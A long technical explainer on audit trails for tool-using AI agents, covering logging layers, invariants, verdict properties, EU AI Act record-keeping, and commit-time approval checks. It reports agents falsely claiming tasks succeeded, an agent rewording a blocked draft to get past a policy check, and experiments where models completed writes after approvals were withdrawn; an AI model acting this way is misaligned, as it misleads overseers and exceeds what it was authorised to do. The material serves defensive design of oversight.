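# Agent audit trails: guarantees that hold in one layer and fail in another

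## What an agent audit trail records, and how its layers come to disagree

An agent audit trail is the set of records that someone can later use to establish what an AI agent did, on whose authority, and with what result. The agent is a language model that acts through tools such as database calls, payments, file edits or messages. Several programs, often built by different teams at different times, each record part of a run, and their records can contradict one another. A refund may be marked as completed in one record, appear twice in another and be missing from a third, even though each record can look orderly on its own.

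The harness is the program that runs between the model and its tools. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the word for all the code that executes between one model call and the next. That code parses the model's tool calls, runs them, formats the results, assembles the next prompt and condenses the history when it grows long. It usually writes the run's record too. In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined in *Hearsay*, only the harness wrote the record.

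### One refund through five layers

Suppose a customer-support agent proposes to refund one order. The model outputs structured text containing the name of a refund tool, an order number, and an amount. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself, so the refund doesn't happen until another program acts on the request.

The approval layer comes first. LangChain, which makes frameworks for building agents, supplies a component that checks each proposed tool call against a policy. If the call needs review, the component saves the run's state and waits for a person to approve, edit or reject the call, or to answer in the tool's place. It then records the person's decision.

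In the harness layer, the harness takes the arguments out of the approved request, calls the payment service, and puts the reply into the conversation for the model's next turn. It also marks the refund as completed in its own saved state. The harness writes all of this. (Some tools work differently. For web search and code execution, Anthropic's servers can run the tool, and then the model's vendor writes the result and the harness only reads it.)

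The payment service is the outside system. It moves the money and adds a row to its own database under its own identifier. It has no access to the plan or the approval. A run's effect is the lasting change it makes outside the harness, in this case the payment and the new row.

Event collection starts when the harness, or a logging library inside it, emits an event describing the call. Collection software buffers events and sends them over a network, and can lose some on the way. In the storage layer, archive software appends whatever arrives to a log, perhaps with a digest that exposes later changes.

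It may be impossible to match these traces afterwards. tianpan.co's *The Audit Trail Mismatch*, a practitioner's blog post, follows the request "send the Q2 report to my CFO" through the logs of a chat window, an agent, an email tool and an email provider. Each system uses its own identifiers and doesn't pass them on. To show that the user authorised the message, an engineer has to match rows by user or customer account and approximate time, across clocks that differ by several hundred milliseconds. The post gives an illustration rather than measurements, but it separates three facts that are easily confused: what the user asked for, what call the agent composed, and what the tool executed. A log can record one of these accurately without showing whether the user authorised the action.

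Shah and Kathrotia use a different division. They count four stores that an agent reads and writes (the prompt, the session history, the environment and the long-term memory) and want approvals and the audit log kept in a separate store that the agent cannot modify. Their scheme is suited to studying how bad content gets into a run, whereas the five layers follow a single effect from permission to archive.

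### Ten refunds and four counts

An invariant is a statement that must stay true throughout a run, for example "no payment without an approval". *Abstraction Functions & Rep Invariants* (2024), a reading for an MIT programming course, explains that a component can guarantee an invariant only if it controls all the state the invariant depends on. Its example is a software object for a tweet, which nobody should be able to change after its creation. The object keeps its timestamp private but returns a reference to the underlying date, so a caller who adds an hour to that date changes the tweet.

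A harness meant to guarantee that every approved refund is paid once is in a weaker position than the tweet, because it controls its own list of completed refunds but has never controlled the payment service's database.

In a constructed example, a reviewer approves an agent to issue ten refunds, R1 to R10, once each. The run ends without an error, and someone then looks in four places.

| Layer | What it holds after the run | "Each approved refund appears exactly once" |
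|---|---|---|
| Approval | A plan that lists 10 refunds | Holds |
| Harness | 10 refunds marked completed | Holds |
| Outside system (payment service) | 11 payments, two of them for R4 | Fails |
| Storage | 9 log entries, none for R9; the hash chain verifies | Fails |

Event collection has no row because in this example it keeps nothing after passing an event on. The hash chain, in which each entry carries a digest that depends on all the earlier ones, verifies because nobody has altered the nine entries since the archive stored them. The invariant "the log is unchanged since writing" holds in the storage layer, but it doesn't cover R9, which never reached that layer.

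Whether an audit catches the double payment of R4 depends on how the invariant is worded. An auditor who tests only that every payment carries the number of an approved refund will pass the run, because all eleven payments do. The second R4 payment violates the stricter invariant that every payment uses up one approval. Checking only that every log entry corresponds to a real payment would also miss a problem, since all nine entries do, but the R9 payment and one of the two R4 payments have no entry of their own. Comparing totals would be an even weaker check. If the extra R4 payment had left an entry, the archive would hold ten entries, the same number as the plan, with R9 still missing.

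Even the payment service's rows don't confirm what the customer received. Stripe's *Refund bank transfer payments* defines the status "succeeded" to mean that Stripe expects the refund to arrive in the customer's bank, and the status changes again if the bank returns the money. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* says that with some bank debits, a customer can receive two credits if the merchant issues a refund while the customer's bank also opens a dispute.

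### Why a check in one layer does not carry to the next

Most applications keep their more complicated rules in application code, but agents increasingly bypass that code and write directly to the database. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) asked two models to write updates governed by six rules that the database's schema did not enforce, such as a cap of five advisees per instructor. Each model was tested five times on each rule, for a total of 60 trials. When the prompt left the rules out, none of the 60 answers contained a check of any kind. Even a flawless check in the application would have made no difference, because these writes never pass through it.

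Stating the rules in the prompt was of limited help. In 40 of 60 trials, the model made the write conditional, so a write that would break the rule changes zero rows and raises no error. The caller can detect this only by checking the row count. A harness that treats the absence of an error as success would record an update that never happened. Kalumin and Deshpande classified the code by reading it and used a single schema, so their figures describe what models write but are weak evidence of how often production databases go wrong.

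Similarly, an agent's tool calls can complete even when it doesn't finish its task. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email, 99.7% of one model's 1,170 tool calls completed without an observed failure, but that rate doesn't measure whether the tasks were finished. In one inbox-sorting scenario, all six fixed checks passed even though the agent had hit its step limit before finishing the work.

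An approval's recorded status can also lag behind execution. LangChain warns developers that if a reviewer answers several pending approvals together and one answer is invalid, the tools for the others can run while their approvals still show as pending. Answering those approvals again runs the tools a second time.

### The end-to-end argument

The general principle is older than agents. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) asked where in a layered system a guarantee belongs. Their main example is a program that copies a file from computer A's disk to computer B's. The disk may return bad data, software may copy it wrongly, a processor may glitch, the network may drop or repeat a packet, and either machine may crash partway. A perfectly reliable network prevents only the network errors, so the program still has to read the finished copy back from B's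 disk and compare its checksum with the original's. Once the program does that, a better network reduces the number of retries but doesn't make the copy more correct.

A network at M.I.T. verified a checksum on every hop between gateways, and programmers wrongly assumed that this made transmission reliable. One gateway had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once per million bytes while copying data between its own buffers, where no checksum applied. The fault corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files by hand with old printed listings. The checksums worked for the transfers between gateways, just as the hash chain works for the nine refund entries it covers.

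Saltzer and colleagues make the same point about acknowledgements and duplicates. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed the delivery of each message, but the confirmation was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether the receiving machine had acted on the message. A network can also discard its own duplicate packets, but not a request that an application sends twice, because the two copies look like different messages.

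For an audit trail, the end-to-end argument means checking each invariant where its result matters. For "each customer gets one refund", that place is the payment service's database, or better, the customer's account. For "an auditor can find every refund", it is the archive as the auditor will read it. Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline and stress that one must choose the ends carefully. In a live phone call, the network may drop damaged packets because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. An audit record is much more like a recorded voice message, which needs more accuracy because the listener comes later and cannot ask.

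The argument applies less fully to errors that retrying can't fix. File copying tolerates late detection because the program can copy the file again, but retrying can't undo a double payment or a misdirected email. For effects like these, an early check that prevents the error is more valuable than the file example suggests, though it can't replace the comparison at the end.

### Four ways a record can be wrong

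Dai and colleagues removed information from records, changed it, or added events that never happened to see whether readers would notice. When agents act on other people's behalf, a fourth error becomes important: attributing a true event to the wrong party.

R9 is an omission. Dai and colleagues found real omissions in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding tasks. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. If the model puts several calls in one message, SWE-agent rejects the whole message and tells the model to send just one. The saved record then leaves out both the rejected message and the rejection, although everything still in the record is true.

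Invented entries often come from the agent's own account of its work. *HINTBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs that go wrong without any attacker, has a category for them, such as when an email tool returns a failure and the agent tells the user that the message was sent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome for this reason. An agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Harness code can also invent entries. When a reviewer answers in a tool's place, LangChain's component writes the tool's message itself, and the model receives it as a successful result although the tool never ran. Recent versions mark these messages so that other software can distinguish them from real tool output.

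An altered entry records a real event but gets a detail wrong, such as a failing test recorded as passing or a $40 refund recorded as $400. A hash chain exposes changes made after the entry is stored, but an entry that was already wrong when it arrived will still pass the chain's check.

Wrong attribution can be the hardest of the four to detect, because all the amounts and counts may agree. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes the common case, in which a system logs an agent's call exactly as it would log the user's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces the failure to shared service accounts, agents that serve several people without recording whom each task was for, and identity systems that don't link an agent to an accountable person. Checking the payment service's records may not help, because if the service received only a shared credential, its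 records won't identify the actor any better.

### Debugging logs and records for a sceptic

Engineers who debug an agent mostly trust the program that wrote the log. They have its source code, can often rerun the task, and want to find the step that failed. A regulator or a customer in a dispute did not see the run and may suspect the operator.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, which may be enough for debugging, but it omits that a policy check blocked the first draft, that the agent tried again with different wording, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the policy. Nian and colleagues treat such a case as undecidable, because if the log lacks a field that a rule depends on,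 more entries of the same kind cannot show whether the agent complied. Existing logs often lack such fields. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed stored agent runs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, so for rules that depend on earlier events, the checker could only flag risky types of action.

A sceptic also needs a reason to believe the fields that are present. Dai and colleagues call a record *hearsay* when only its writer backs it, and *evidentiary* when someone who was not there can check it without trusting that writer. By this standard, the harness's ten completed refunds and the archive's nine entries are weak support for each other, because both began as output of the same harness. The eleven payments come from a different company's software, and without them no one would learn about R4.

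## Deciding what the record must be able to prove

Before choosing logging software, the builder of an audit trail should write down the invariant behind each guarantee, the layer where someone will check it, and the fields a later examiner will need to check it again. This comes first because nobody can add missing fields to a log afterward.

The rule "refunds over $100 need prior approval" doesn't specify whose approval counts, whether the approval is for a particular amount, or whether it must come before the agent sends the payment request or only before the money moves. Once these points are settled, the log also needs to record the approver's identity and role, the approved amount, and the times of the approval and the payment.

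### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to deliver and work back to the record. They write the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the finding under a stated policy (either "comply" or "violate"), r is the responsible person or component, and σ is whatever protects the supporting record from later changes. A full verdict might be that the agent refunded $400 on a given order (s), on a second attempt after a policy check blocked the first (c), in compliance with the approval rule (ν), at a named clerk's request (r), according to a signed log (σ).

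Each part depends on a different property of the record. Nian and colleagues call these properties action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity. Any one of them can fail while the other four hold. Nian and colleagues argue informally that these five are enough, and acknowledge that new kinds of agent may need more.

Four of their measures are especially useful for designing a log. Action coverage is the share of policy-relevant actions that left any trace in the record. In the earlier ten-refund run, the payment service made eleven payments and the archive held nine entries, so coverage of the payments is 9/11, or about 82%. Someone with only the archive could not calculate this, because the count of eleven comes from the payment service. Measuring coverage requires either a test with known actions or an outside system's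 own list of actions.

Record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields that survive per action, counting only actions that left a trace. Suppose an examiner needs the order number, amount, payee and payment identifier, and every entry lacks only the identifier. Fidelity is 75%, but the examiner can't reliably match any entry to a payment.

To measure lifecycle coverage, Nian and colleagues divide a run into stretches of consecutive steps in the same phase, such as approval, execution or retry, and calculate the share of stretches that the record shows. They also measure gap burden, the total length of the missing stretches, because a run with 90% coverage could be missing one step or a thousand. An auditor who has only the log and sees no retry in it can't use either figure to tell whether no retry happened or the harness didn't record one. Explicit markers at the start and end of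 each phase might settle this, but Nian and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

Policy decidability is the share of written policies for which the record yields "comply" or "violate". If a company has five rules and its log is enough to decide three, policy decidability is 60%. The measure weights every rule equally, so adding rules that are easy to check raises it even if the log still isn't enough to decide the important ones.

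Nian and colleagues define a run as auditable if all its measures reach the thresholds set for that deployment. They offer no guidance on choosing the thresholds, so in practice the list of fields for each rule is more useful than the overall score.

### When one field is missing

Nian and colleagues' central proposition is that the verdict on a machine-checkable rule is "undecidable" if one of the rule's required fields is missing from the records of all the steps that could supply those fields. Here, those steps are payments and approvals. The proposition follows because a verdict needs every required field. They say this isn't a deep result, but it means that leaving a single field out of the log's design can make every rule that uses it undecidable.

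Suppose the log shows a $400 refund, R7, paid at 14:05, and an approval for R7 with no time. A manager may have approved the refund at 13:50, or a supervisor may have noticed the payment at 14:20 and approved it then to complete the file. The record is the same in both cases, but only the first complies with the rule that approval must come before payment. Recording the approval time would distinguish them, and so would a sequence number shared by approvals and payments, since the rule depends only on their order.

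Now suppose the log records the time of the approval but not who gave it. An approval at 13:50 could have come from a manager, from the clerk who requested the refund, or from the agent's own service account. The log can still show whether the rule was followed if the company accepts any approval, but not if the approver must be a manager other than the requester. The company therefore has to decide who may approve a refund before it designs the log.

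The proposition is a good test of a log's design but too coarse for individual refunds. If the log holds an approval time for only one refund out of ten, the proposition doesn't apply because the field is not absent everywhere, yet the other nine refunds may still be undecidable. The proposition can also be too strict, because if every refund in a run was under $100, a complete log is enough to establish that the agent complied, even without a field for approvers.

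### Auditing an incomplete log

An older method handles such cases one fact at a time. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) developed it in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* for hospitals that must show they shared patient data lawfully. They use the log to classify each elementary statement, such as "this manager approved R7 at 13:50", as true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks as much of a rule as the log allows and returns a "residual policy" containing only what is still undecided. They prove that the algorithm always finishes, and that any later, fuller version of the log satisfies the original rule exactly when it satisfies the residual policy.

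In this style, the refund rule becomes: for every refund r, amount a and time t, if the agent pays amount a for refund r at time t and a is over $100, then an authorised person approved r before t. Suppose the log holds three payments. R3 was for $40, so the rule doesn't restrict it. R8 was for $250, and a manager approved it ten minutes earlier, so it passes. R7 is the $400 refund whose approval time is unknown. The algorithm returns two conditions that still need checking: an authorised person approved R7 before 14:05, and every refund over $100 not yet examined also had prior approval.

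The second condition separates "no violation found" from "compliant". R7 may pass, but the rule also covers refunds missing from the log, such as R9 in the earlier example. An auditor can remove the condition only with evidence that no other refunds exist, for example the payment service's own list for the period. Software that treats a missing entry as proof that nothing happened removes the condition without that evidence.

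Proving a violation of this rule also requires complete records. If the log shows a $400 payment and no approval, the approval may be in a system the auditor hasn't searched. The auditor can record a finding of "violate" only when they know that the approval records are complete. An operator can therefore benefit from keeping poor records. A company can close that gap with a separate rule requiring a retrievable approval record for every payment over $100, so that failing to produce one is itself a breach.

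Garg and colleagues describe four kinds of incompleteness, which call for different responses:

- The rule may concern the future. One of their examples requires a hospital to answer a patient's request within 30 days, so an auditor who looks on day four has to wait.
- The fact may be in another system's log, and the auditor has to obtain it.
- The rule may depend on a judgement, such as whether an earlier reply was feasible, and a person has to supply the answer.
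- The log may omit past events altogether, which calls for evidence of completeness from outside it.

Nian and colleagues point out that later analysis can't recreate a field that no system captured, and that signing a log afterwards can't show that nobody changed it beforehand.

Garg and colleagues estimated how much of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, software could check. Of the 84 clauses about transmitting data, software could settle every elementary statement in 17 and at least 80% of the elementary statements in another 24. The share may well be higher for refund rules, since many are more mechanical than medical privacy rules, but a person would still have to apply a rule such as "refund only reasonable complaints." The method also assumes that the log's entries are correct. As the log grows, a fact can change from unknown to true or false, but never from true to false, so an invented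 approval would permanently satisfy a rule that requires one.

### What the experiments support

Nian and colleagues back their framework with three sets of results, all from tools they developed. The first is a scan of six open-source agent projects, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, for security flaws. The scanner produced 617 findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Applying these security findings to audit trails means inferring that a system that doesn't validate its tools' inputs probably doesn't keep trustworthy records of them either. That is plausible, but the scan didn't measure whether any project logged its approvals or retries. Some of the 617 findings may also be wrong. Only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and when a later version scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automated triage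 set aside 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

The second set is about the delay that checking and recording add. The program Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against policy, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It also writes a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds, whereas a model's reply typically takes between one and thirty seconds. Aegis stopped all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. This is good evidence that checking and recording every call is fast enough to be practical. It doesn't show that the log is complete, because an effect that bypasses the interception point leaves no entry, and Aegis only partly records who delegated the task.

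In the third set, the logs are gone and only the agents' final text survives. The method adds a faint statistical pattern to each agent's choice of words as it writes, and an auditor with the key can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. When the experimenters stripped out all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 22–24%, against at most about 4% for the comparison methods. The method works only if someone switched it on before the run. It can't recover a payment, an amount or an approval time, and Nian and colleagues state that it doesn't support policy checking.

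No experiment included a full audit that measured all five properties on one deployed system and ended with a verdict. The case for listing required fields in advance therefore rests mostly on the proposition's logic, which is sound without the experiments.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A shop's refund agent would usually fall outside both groups, but an agent that assesses loan applicants would not.

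Article 12 requires such systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the product after sale, and monitoring its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws can change the period. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a software project's compliance guide, also gives ten years for high-risk systems, but in the Act that period applies to technical documentation, under Article 18.

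These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. Days before the earlier date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of the three articles. A provider that lawfully put a type of system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. For Annex I products, the European Commission can limit specific duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where product law already gives equal protection.

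The Act requires few of the invariants that matter to someone investigating a refund. It requires systems to be able to log events, and it sets a purpose for the logs and a minimum retention period. It doesn't specify which fields to log, apart from a short list for remote biometric identification, and the appliedAI Institute finds no specific guidance in it on what data to record. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) don't require proof that every event reached the archive, a link between each approval and its payment, or a way to detect later changes to the record.

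Article 12's general purposes leave room for argument about what must be logged. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that where people and AI share high-risk work, logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy the article, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose recording approvals, waivers and the reasons for them as separate events. In one of their scenarios, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs the model version, prompt templates and settings in use that day, and the approval for deploying them. A log of individual tool calls can easily omit all of these, so a builder should record them at the start of each run whether or not Article 12 requires it.

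ISO/IEC 24970, a technical standard on AI system logging, may eventually narrow the gap. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached its final draft by 5 June 2026. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, was still at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote. It is meant to supply the formal mapping to the Act, so that a provider who follows it can be presumed to comply. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logged events, and lists June 2027 as the planned date for the European edition. Builders who need a list of log fields before then have to write their own.

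### Invariants by layer

The table does this for the refund agent, and the same structure works for other effects. The last column applies only to high-risk systems.

| Invariant | Where to check it | Fields an examiner needs | Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every refund over $100 has prior approval from a manager other than the requester | Approval records against the payment service | Refund number, amount, requester, approver and role, order of approval and payment | Leave open |
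| The payment matches what the manager approved | Payment service | Approved order, amount and payee; the same three as paid | Leave open |
| Each approved refund is paid once | Payment service | Approval number on every payment, payment identifier, final status | Leave open |
| The harness marks a refund complete only after the payment service confirms it | Harness | Payment service's reply, payment identifier, time of each status change | Leave open |
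| Blocked, rejected and repeated attempts stay visible | Harness | Attempt number, policy decision and reason, link to the next attempt | Open to argument |
| Every event the harness emits reaches the archive | Event collection | Run number, sequence number, start and end markers, final count | Require the capability to log, not proof of arrival |
| Every payment has an archive entry, and every entry has a payment | Archive against the payment service | Payment identifier in both, period covered, the service's full list | Leave open |
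| Nobody has changed a stored entry | Storage | Digests or signatures, and a copy of the latest one held elsewhere | Leave open |
| An examiner can tell which configuration was running | Harness | Model version, prompt version, tool list, policy version, deployment approval | Open to argument |
| Logs remain readable for at least six months | Storage | Time of writing, retention setting, record of deletions | Require retention of logs under the company's control |

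## Tying an approval to the change that is committed

Refund R8 passed the earlier rule because a manager had approved it ten minutes before the payment. In those ten minutes, the manager may have withdrawn the approval, or the customer may have accepted a replacement, which removes the reason for the refund. The harness may have sent the payment service a different amount or payee than the manager saw. Or the refund may have gone through as approved but also set off a database trigger that changed something nobody had approved. In all four cases, the log can show a genuine approval followed by a successful payment.

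A "time-of-check to time-of-use" defect occurs when a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program then acts on the old answer. Agents are especially exposed because a model may plan for minutes and a reviewer may answer hours later. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent with two sessions. One session queued a file write for approval, but the other got its own approval and changed the same file first. When the runtime released the queued write, it checked the user, path, operation and permission version, found them all valid, and overwrote the newer content. The researchers saw this in one live run. In separate scripted tests, requiring the file to still be at the approved revision blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites.

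Timing explains only some of the known defects. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for defects, since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval remained valid after something changed, such as when a script was rewritten or an operator tightened a policy while the action waited in a queue. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the approval had never covered what ran. For instance, one product's dialog left out some of a command's arguments, and another product accepted an approval for one machine on a different machine. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection is a good guide to the kinds of defect but not to how common they are.

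Some of these defects also corrupt the audit trail. OSV (2026), a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, lists an OpenClaw defect in which both the approval screen and the stored approval held text that didn't match the command OpenClaw would execute. The mismatch would have misled both the approver and any auditor who relied on the stored approval. The fix ties the approval to the command's exact arguments and keeps the readable text only as a preview.

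A check on the right fields can still fail if the program rebuilds the action afterwards. In *From Approval to Execution*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two executions that checked the same fields in a workflow program called Lobster. The first was unsafe because it reread the workflow after the check from a file that could have changed, while the second ran the unchangeable copy it had checked and was safe. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a program must either use the checked copy or check and use the final version in one uninterrupted step. Five repairs in released software prevented all 60 out-of-scope effects tested.

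### Commit-time authorization

Santos-Grueiro's proposal, commit-time authorization, moves the decisive check to the moment of commit, when the service makes the change permanent. At that moment at least one complete justification must hold for the exact change. A justification has up to five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What must be true at commit | Refund R8 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A trusted issuer's approval is live and covers this exact change | The manager has not withdrawn approval of R8 |
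| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | The order is at the version the manager reviewed |
| Dependency | Every step that had to come first is complete | The fraud check has finished |
| Binding | The request is the approved change | Order, amount and payee all match |
| Eligibility | The route to the service is still permitted | Nobody has cancelled the agent's run |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding, while the other three depend on the action. If x is the current state together with the exact change requested, and C is the set of justifications offered, the rule is

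CTA(x, C) ⇔ there is a J in C such that Valid(x, J).

Valid(x, J) means that J contains every required kind of evidence, that each piece comes from a trusted issuer and passes its test, and that every piece names J. A weaker rule would accept the change if every required kind of evidence existed, even if the pieces came from different justifications.

For example, an owner gives approval 3 when a support ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for that version. The owner later withdraws approval 4 but never approval 3. A checker that looks for a live approval finds approval 3. When it looks for evidence that matches the current ticket, it finds approval 4's claim about version 8. Both claims are authentic and current, but no live approval covers a change to version 8. Commit-time authorization refuses the change because the claims belong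 to different approvals.

This combination appears only in Santos-Grueiro's constructed tests, not in the 17 advisories. An auditor could still make the same mistake later by joining a table of live approvals to a separate table of versions. Recording the approved version in each approval prevents this.

One complete approval satisfies the rule, so if two managers each approved R8 and one withdrew, the other's approval would still be enough. Santos-Grueiro gives a machine-checked proof that the rule holds for every commit in the model, provided that the policy lists every relevant fact, every protected write passes through the check, and the check and the write form a single step.

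That last condition is difficult to meet when different services hold the approval and the record. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a single-use permit for the exact change, which the approval service issues with an expiry time. The service holding the record uses up the permit in the same transaction as the write. In 300 requests across separate approval and ticket services, designs that reread both services just before writing still let through changes whose approval was withdrawn after the reread, while the reservation design let none through. However, a withdrawal after the reservation is issued has no effect until the reservation expires, so the design guarantees only that the approval was valid at some point within the reservation's lifetime, not at the moment of the write.

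### Whether the model can do the checking

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents stop by themselves. Five models worked on 18 tasks with a prompt that allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact the approval relied on. The table counts the runs that finished the task with an unauthorized change.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
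|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. The "no signal" column overstates the models' carelessness, because in 22 of the 36 runs no tool could have revealed the change. The other 14 runs are a fairer test, since the agent's ordinary reading tools would have shown the change. Even in those runs, unauthorized completions ranged from 8 of 14 for GPT to 13 of 14 for Gemma, and Fable had 6 of 11.

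A notice helped every model, but it has to arrive before the model sends the write. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures after a notice happened because Qwen had sent the write together with the preparation step. The status tool mainly helped GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. The other models used it in half their runs or fewer.

LangChain's approval component may give even an attentive model no chance to react to changes made after a request. The component shows the reviewer the state at the time of the request, accepts the approval later, and runs the tool without checking again. Santos-Grueiro changed the owner's records while approval was pending, and in 23 runs LangChain applied 28 writes that were no longer authorized. With one check added before the tool and another in the ticket service, all 28 writes were refused in the matching runs.

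In another LangChain test, all five models sent two writes together, both approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer had a valid approval. LangChain without the added protection applied the second write every time, and the protected version refused it every time. A reviewer might well have wanted both writes, but the policy tied approval to the whole ticket. The same policy also refused writes after changes to fields the agent had never read. Builders should therefore list the facts each approval depends on instead of using one version number for everything.

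The checks are fast. CommitGate, the program that evaluates the justifications, added 0.17–0.63 milliseconds to the median admission time compared with a simpler program that enforced the same policy. It added less than 1 millisecond on average to the complete protected path, which took 47–57 milliseconds, including issuing and using the reservation. These differences measure only the extra time due to CommitGate's general-purpose design. Contention could be a bigger problem. When sixteen workers tried to change one ticket at once, one write succeeded and the other fifteen failed the version check.

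### Comparing approved and observed changes

A request can match its approval in every field and still cause changes that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with EffectMatch, a program that compares the approved changes with the ones a database is about to save.

In their example an application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The approved outcome is a multiset, a collection in which repeated items count separately:

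A = {invoice 4711 status: pending → paid}.

After the agent proposes the database command, EffectMatch checks that the approval applies to the current state and that no earlier execution has used it. It also checks every route by which the command could save or send something, and stops if it finds one it can neither observe nor block. It then runs the command inside a transaction that it holds open, while audit triggers record each write to the registered tables.

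The command reports success, but another trigger has also added a notification. The observed outcome is

E = {invoice 4711 status: pending → paid; insert notification for 4711}.

If EffectMatch has established that it saw every change within its boundary, the verdict is "exact" when E equals A and "diverged" when they differ. Otherwise, the verdict is "indeterminate". The verdict for invoice 4711 is "diverged", so EffectMatch rolls back both writes before commit and the invoice stays pending. EffectMatch also saves the decision, which stops later workers from starting the reconciliation tasks that depend on the payment.

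An approval entry has to specify whether to compare it with the list of writes or with the net change, because the two can differ. If one write changes a value and another changes it back, the list has two entries but the net change is empty.

Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on 206 public tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, running each version of a task three times. EffectMatch saved all 618 clean runs and no incorrect results. Direct execution saved 354 incorrect results when the researchers left out a write and 138 when they duplicated one. These tests are good evidence that the comparison works. But the approved outcome for each task was the saved result of an earlier clean run, so the tests provide little evidence about whether anyone could have specified the right outcome in advance.

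To address that, the researchers ran a smaller test on twelve tasks, working out each approved outcome beforehand from the request, the initial data and the business rules. They then introduced faults by omitting or duplicating writes, altering values or changing extra fields. Thirty-nine combinations of task and fault produced a wrong result, and EffectMatch rejected all of them in each of three repetitions. It accepted 27 runs with a duplicated write because the final state was still the approved one. That is reasonable when the write sets an invoice to "paid", but enforcing a single-payment rule requires counting each payment.

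Specifying outcomes will probably take the most work in practice. In one of the twelve tasks, a customer cancels what remains of an order after a phone has arrived but before its case has shipped. The approved outcome has to leave the phone alone, cancel the case, and refund exactly 35 using the original split payment method. Someone has to write much of the business rule a second time, independently of the agent's tools. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary check at the end of the transaction could also catch the extra notification if it were given such an outcome and a complete view of the changes.

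The term "exact" applies only within the certified boundary. For the PostgreSQL database, the operator must register the relevant tables, triggers and functions, and restrict network access. Administrators must keep permissions, function code and outside isolation stable during the run. The tests covered five classes of boundary problem, not everything a database, its extensions or the operating system might do.

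Outside services are harder still, because EffectMatch can't hold most payments open for inspection. It can restrict the request and read the result afterwards, but a mismatch found then only stops later steps and can't undo the payment. In a test on GitHub, reading an issue back after an update showed that its title had changed, but not who had changed it. EffectMatch would protect a refund agent's own order database better than the payment itself.

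### What current runtimes bind an approval to

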